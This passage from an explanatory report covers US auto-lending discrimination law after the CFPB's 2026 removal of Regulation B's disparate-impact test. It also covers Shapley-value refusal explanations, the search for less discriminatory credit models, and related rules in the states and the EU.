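For almost 50 years, Regulation B recognized disparate impact through what it called the effects test. A challenger first had to show that the lender's rule hurt a protected group disproportionately. The lender could then defend the rule by showing that it served a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The challenger could still win by showing that a less harmful rule would serve that need equally well.

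The CFPB proposed removing the effects test in November 2025 and published the final rule on April 22, 2026, with few changes despite more than 60,000 comments. The rule took effect on July 21. According to the National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, Regulation B now forbids a neutral criterion only if the lender deliberately uses it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. The two-year employment requirement would therefore be legal under Regulation B unless the lender adopted it to exclude Black applicants.

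The change matters more for car loans than for mortgages, because a separate law, the Fair Housing Act, still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans. In 2013 the CFPB issued guidance warning auto lenders, which relied on disparate impact, and the racial gap in interest rates narrowed afterward. Congress overturned that guidance in 2018, before this change.

For-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs. They can still design a loan for people with low incomes or little credit history, since neither is a protected characteristic.

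### The lawsuits against the new rule

The dispute is mainly about what Congress meant. The CFPB argues that the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, partly because its text refers to the consequences of actions. The credit law has no equally clear phrase, which supports the CFPB's reading. But NCLC points out that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed the effects test, and that Congress later amended the law several times without rejecting it.

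Two groups of plaintiffs are asking federal courts to strike down the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three others sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026, arguing in part that the CFPB did not properly weigh the rule's costs and benefits. Two of the four plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are fair-lending compliance firms, according to Relman Colfax's *NFHA versus Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

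Even if the rule survives, a borrower could bring a disparate-impact claim under the credit law itself. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. But the borrower would have to persuade the court that the CFPB's reading is wrong, and she could not expect the CFPB to bring the case for her.

### Giving a refused applicant reasons

Lenders must still explain a refusal, a duty the 2026 rule did not change. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant she can ask for them. Saying only that her score was too low is not specific enough.

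A scorecard shows the lender how many points the applicant lost on each input. In a boosted-tree model, the effect of one input depends on the others. Lenders can handle this with Shapley values, which show how much each input contributes to the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and someone else's.

Suppose a model uses only two inputs and makes these predictions:

| | Five years in job | Six months in job |
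|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 10% | 12% |
| Two late payments | 18% | 30% |

The warehouse worker has two late payments and has been in her job for six months, so her predicted risk is 30%. The lender compares her with someone who has no late payments, five years in the job and a predicted risk of 10%, so it has to explain a difference of 20 percentage points.

Adding the late payments first raises the risk by 8 points, from 10% to 18%. Adding them after the short time in the job raises it by 18 points, from 12% to 30%. The average of these two increases, 13 points, is the Shapley value for late payments. The same calculation gives 7 points for time in the job, so the lender would list late payments as the main reason. When a model has hundreds of inputs, software averages over many possible orders or uses a shortcut designed for decision trees.

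The ranking depends on whom the warehouse worker is compared with. If the lender approves anyone with a risk below 20%, it would approve someone with two late payments and five years in the job. Compared with that person, she is riskier only because her job is new. Both explanations are accurate. The second is more useful to her because she can apply again when she has been in her job longer, whereas she cannot undo a late payment.

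Overlapping inputs can also hide the main reason. If six measures of overdrafts each add 2 points of risk and a small down payment adds 5, overdrafts matter most, but each measure ranks below the down payment. A lender can fix this by adding up the points from related inputs, as long as the combined reason isn't as vague as "bank account activity," which would tell the applicant very little.

Many car buyers are never told why a lender refused them or offered worse terms. When a dealer sends an application to several lenders and the buyer accepts one lender's loan, the others do not have to tell her why they refused. Regulation B also doesn't entitle a buyer to reasons if she accepts a loan on worse terms than she asked for. If a new model raises the care worker's rate from 19% to 22% and she signs, she may never find out why.

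### Credit reports and bank records

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 limits the data that lenders can get from credit bureaus and similar companies. A lender can obtain someone's report only for a permitted reason, such as a loan application. The law also requires these companies to eventually remove bankruptcies and most other negative information from the reports that auto lenders see.

If a lender refuses someone because of her credit report, it must tell her which bureau supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used. She can then get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes, such as a payment wrongly marked as late, but she can't use this process to challenge a prediction the lender makes from accurate data.

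The law applies to companies that collect information about people and supply it for credit decisions. These can include sellers of rent or bank-account data. The law mostly does not restrict a lender's use of data from its own dealings with a customer, so a bank that trains a model on its customers' transactions faces fewer limits than a finance company that has to buy similar data.

A federal rule finalized in October 2024 would have made it easier for other lenders to get bank data by requiring banks to share a customer's records with companies she authorized. On October 29, 2025, a federal court in Kentucky put the compliance dates on hold while the CFPB reconsiders the rule (Orrick, *District court halts CFPB from enforcing Section 1033 rule*, 2025). The first deadline, April 1, 2026, passed without taking effect (Cozen O'Connor, *Section 1033 Compliance Date*, 2026).

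The CFPB plans to propose a replacement. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Says Data Aggregators Should Pay Fees*, the agency has asked for comments on who may request data on a customer's behalf, whether banks can charge for it, and how to protect security and privacy. Bank data has added little accuracy for people with full credit reports, so even a modest fee might lead lenders not to use it. That would most hurt applicants with little credit history, who probably have the most to gain from bank data.

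### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The effects test gave lenders a reason to look for models that predicted default about as well as their own but harmed protected groups less. They still have that reason in states that recognize disparate impact.

*An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the usual approach. The lender builds a model without using race, then searches for similarly accurate alternatives with smaller disparities. It can only add or drop inputs in a traditional scorecard, but with a flexible model it can also change how the decision trees grow or penalize large gaps between groups during training. It then tests every version on the same past applicants, whose race an auto lender has to estimate.

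Suppose the search produces three alternatives:

| Model | AUC | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.760 | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| A | 0.759 | 60% | 46% | 0.77 |
| B | 0.752 | 59% | 50% | 0.85 |
| C | 0.757 | 52% | 41% | 0.79 |

Model A is an easy choice because it narrows the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Model C narrows the gap only by rejecting more applicants, mostly White ones, which helps nobody. Model B helps Black applicants most but is noticeably less accurate.

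Whether a lender would have to adopt model B depends on how effective an alternative must be compared with the original. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reports that some courts in employment cases have required an alternative to be "equally effective," while the federal agency that handles employment discrimination has suggested "comparably effective." Model B would fail the first standard but might meet the second.

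Suppose the lender makes 10,000 loans, and model B's lower accuracy raises the default rate by half a percentage point, which means 50 more defaults. In the earlier example, a lender made $4,200 on a repaid loan and lost $3,900 on a default, so each extra default costs it $8,100. The total is $405,000, or about $40 a loan. If the lender passed this on, each borrower would pay roughly $1 more a month.

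Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2022) measured the trade-off between profit and fairness on real loan data in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*. They found that lenders could reduce disparities to a reasonable level while giving up relatively little profit. But they compared younger and older borrowers, so the cost of narrowing a racial gap in subprime auto lending could be higher or lower.

One objection is that choosing a model for its racial results is itself discrimination. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a similar argument in a lawsuit against New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, saying the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender could reply that model A applies the same formula to everyone and doesn't use an applicant's race. That reply is weaker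 if the lender rejected a model it otherwise preferred because of that model's effect on one group.

If the lender tries 200 models and picks the one with the smallest gap in approval rates, part of the improvement will be luck. With 1,000 Black applicants in the test data, chance alone could move their measured approval rate by about three percentage points in either direction. The lender should check its chosen model on a new set of applicants and track how many of the additional borrowers default, since an approval that ends in repossession may not help the borrower.

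### What the states are doing

State law can still make a lender liable for disparate impact in auto lending. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

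In 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts attorney general's claims that its automated underwriting harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. Among other things, the attorney general objected to Earnest's use of the average default rate at each applicant's college. An auto lender that scored people by their employer or neighborhood could face a similar claim.

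Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before the law took effect. The 2024 law would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and the new one drops that duty, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The new law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, although a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

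Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers any technology that turns personal data into a score or prediction and materially influences a lending decision. That appears to include ordinary scorecards as well as machine learning. Lenders must tell applicants that they use such a system. If a lender refuses an application, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played and how the applicant can ask what kinds of data it used. A federal refusal notice can also meet this requirement if it contains the same information.

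The applicant can also correct inaccurate data and ask for a person to review the decision. The reviewer must be able to overturn the decision and may not simply accept the model's output. This could help the warehouse worker if she had a good explanation for her late payments. But the lender must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable," and the right to correct data does not cover the score itself.

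A high interest rate triggers these rights only if it is likely to seriously limit someone's access to the loan. A rise from 19% to 22%, which would cost the care worker about $25 a month, might not qualify. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, but borrowers keep any right they already have to sue under Colorado's discrimination laws.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias, document how the system works, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. Lenders must assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. They must also give people a meaningful explanation of its role in decisions that significantly affect them.

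These duties were to start in August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

European lenders have to follow the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

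The AI Act also allows developers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, whereas American auto lenders generally may not ask applicants their race.
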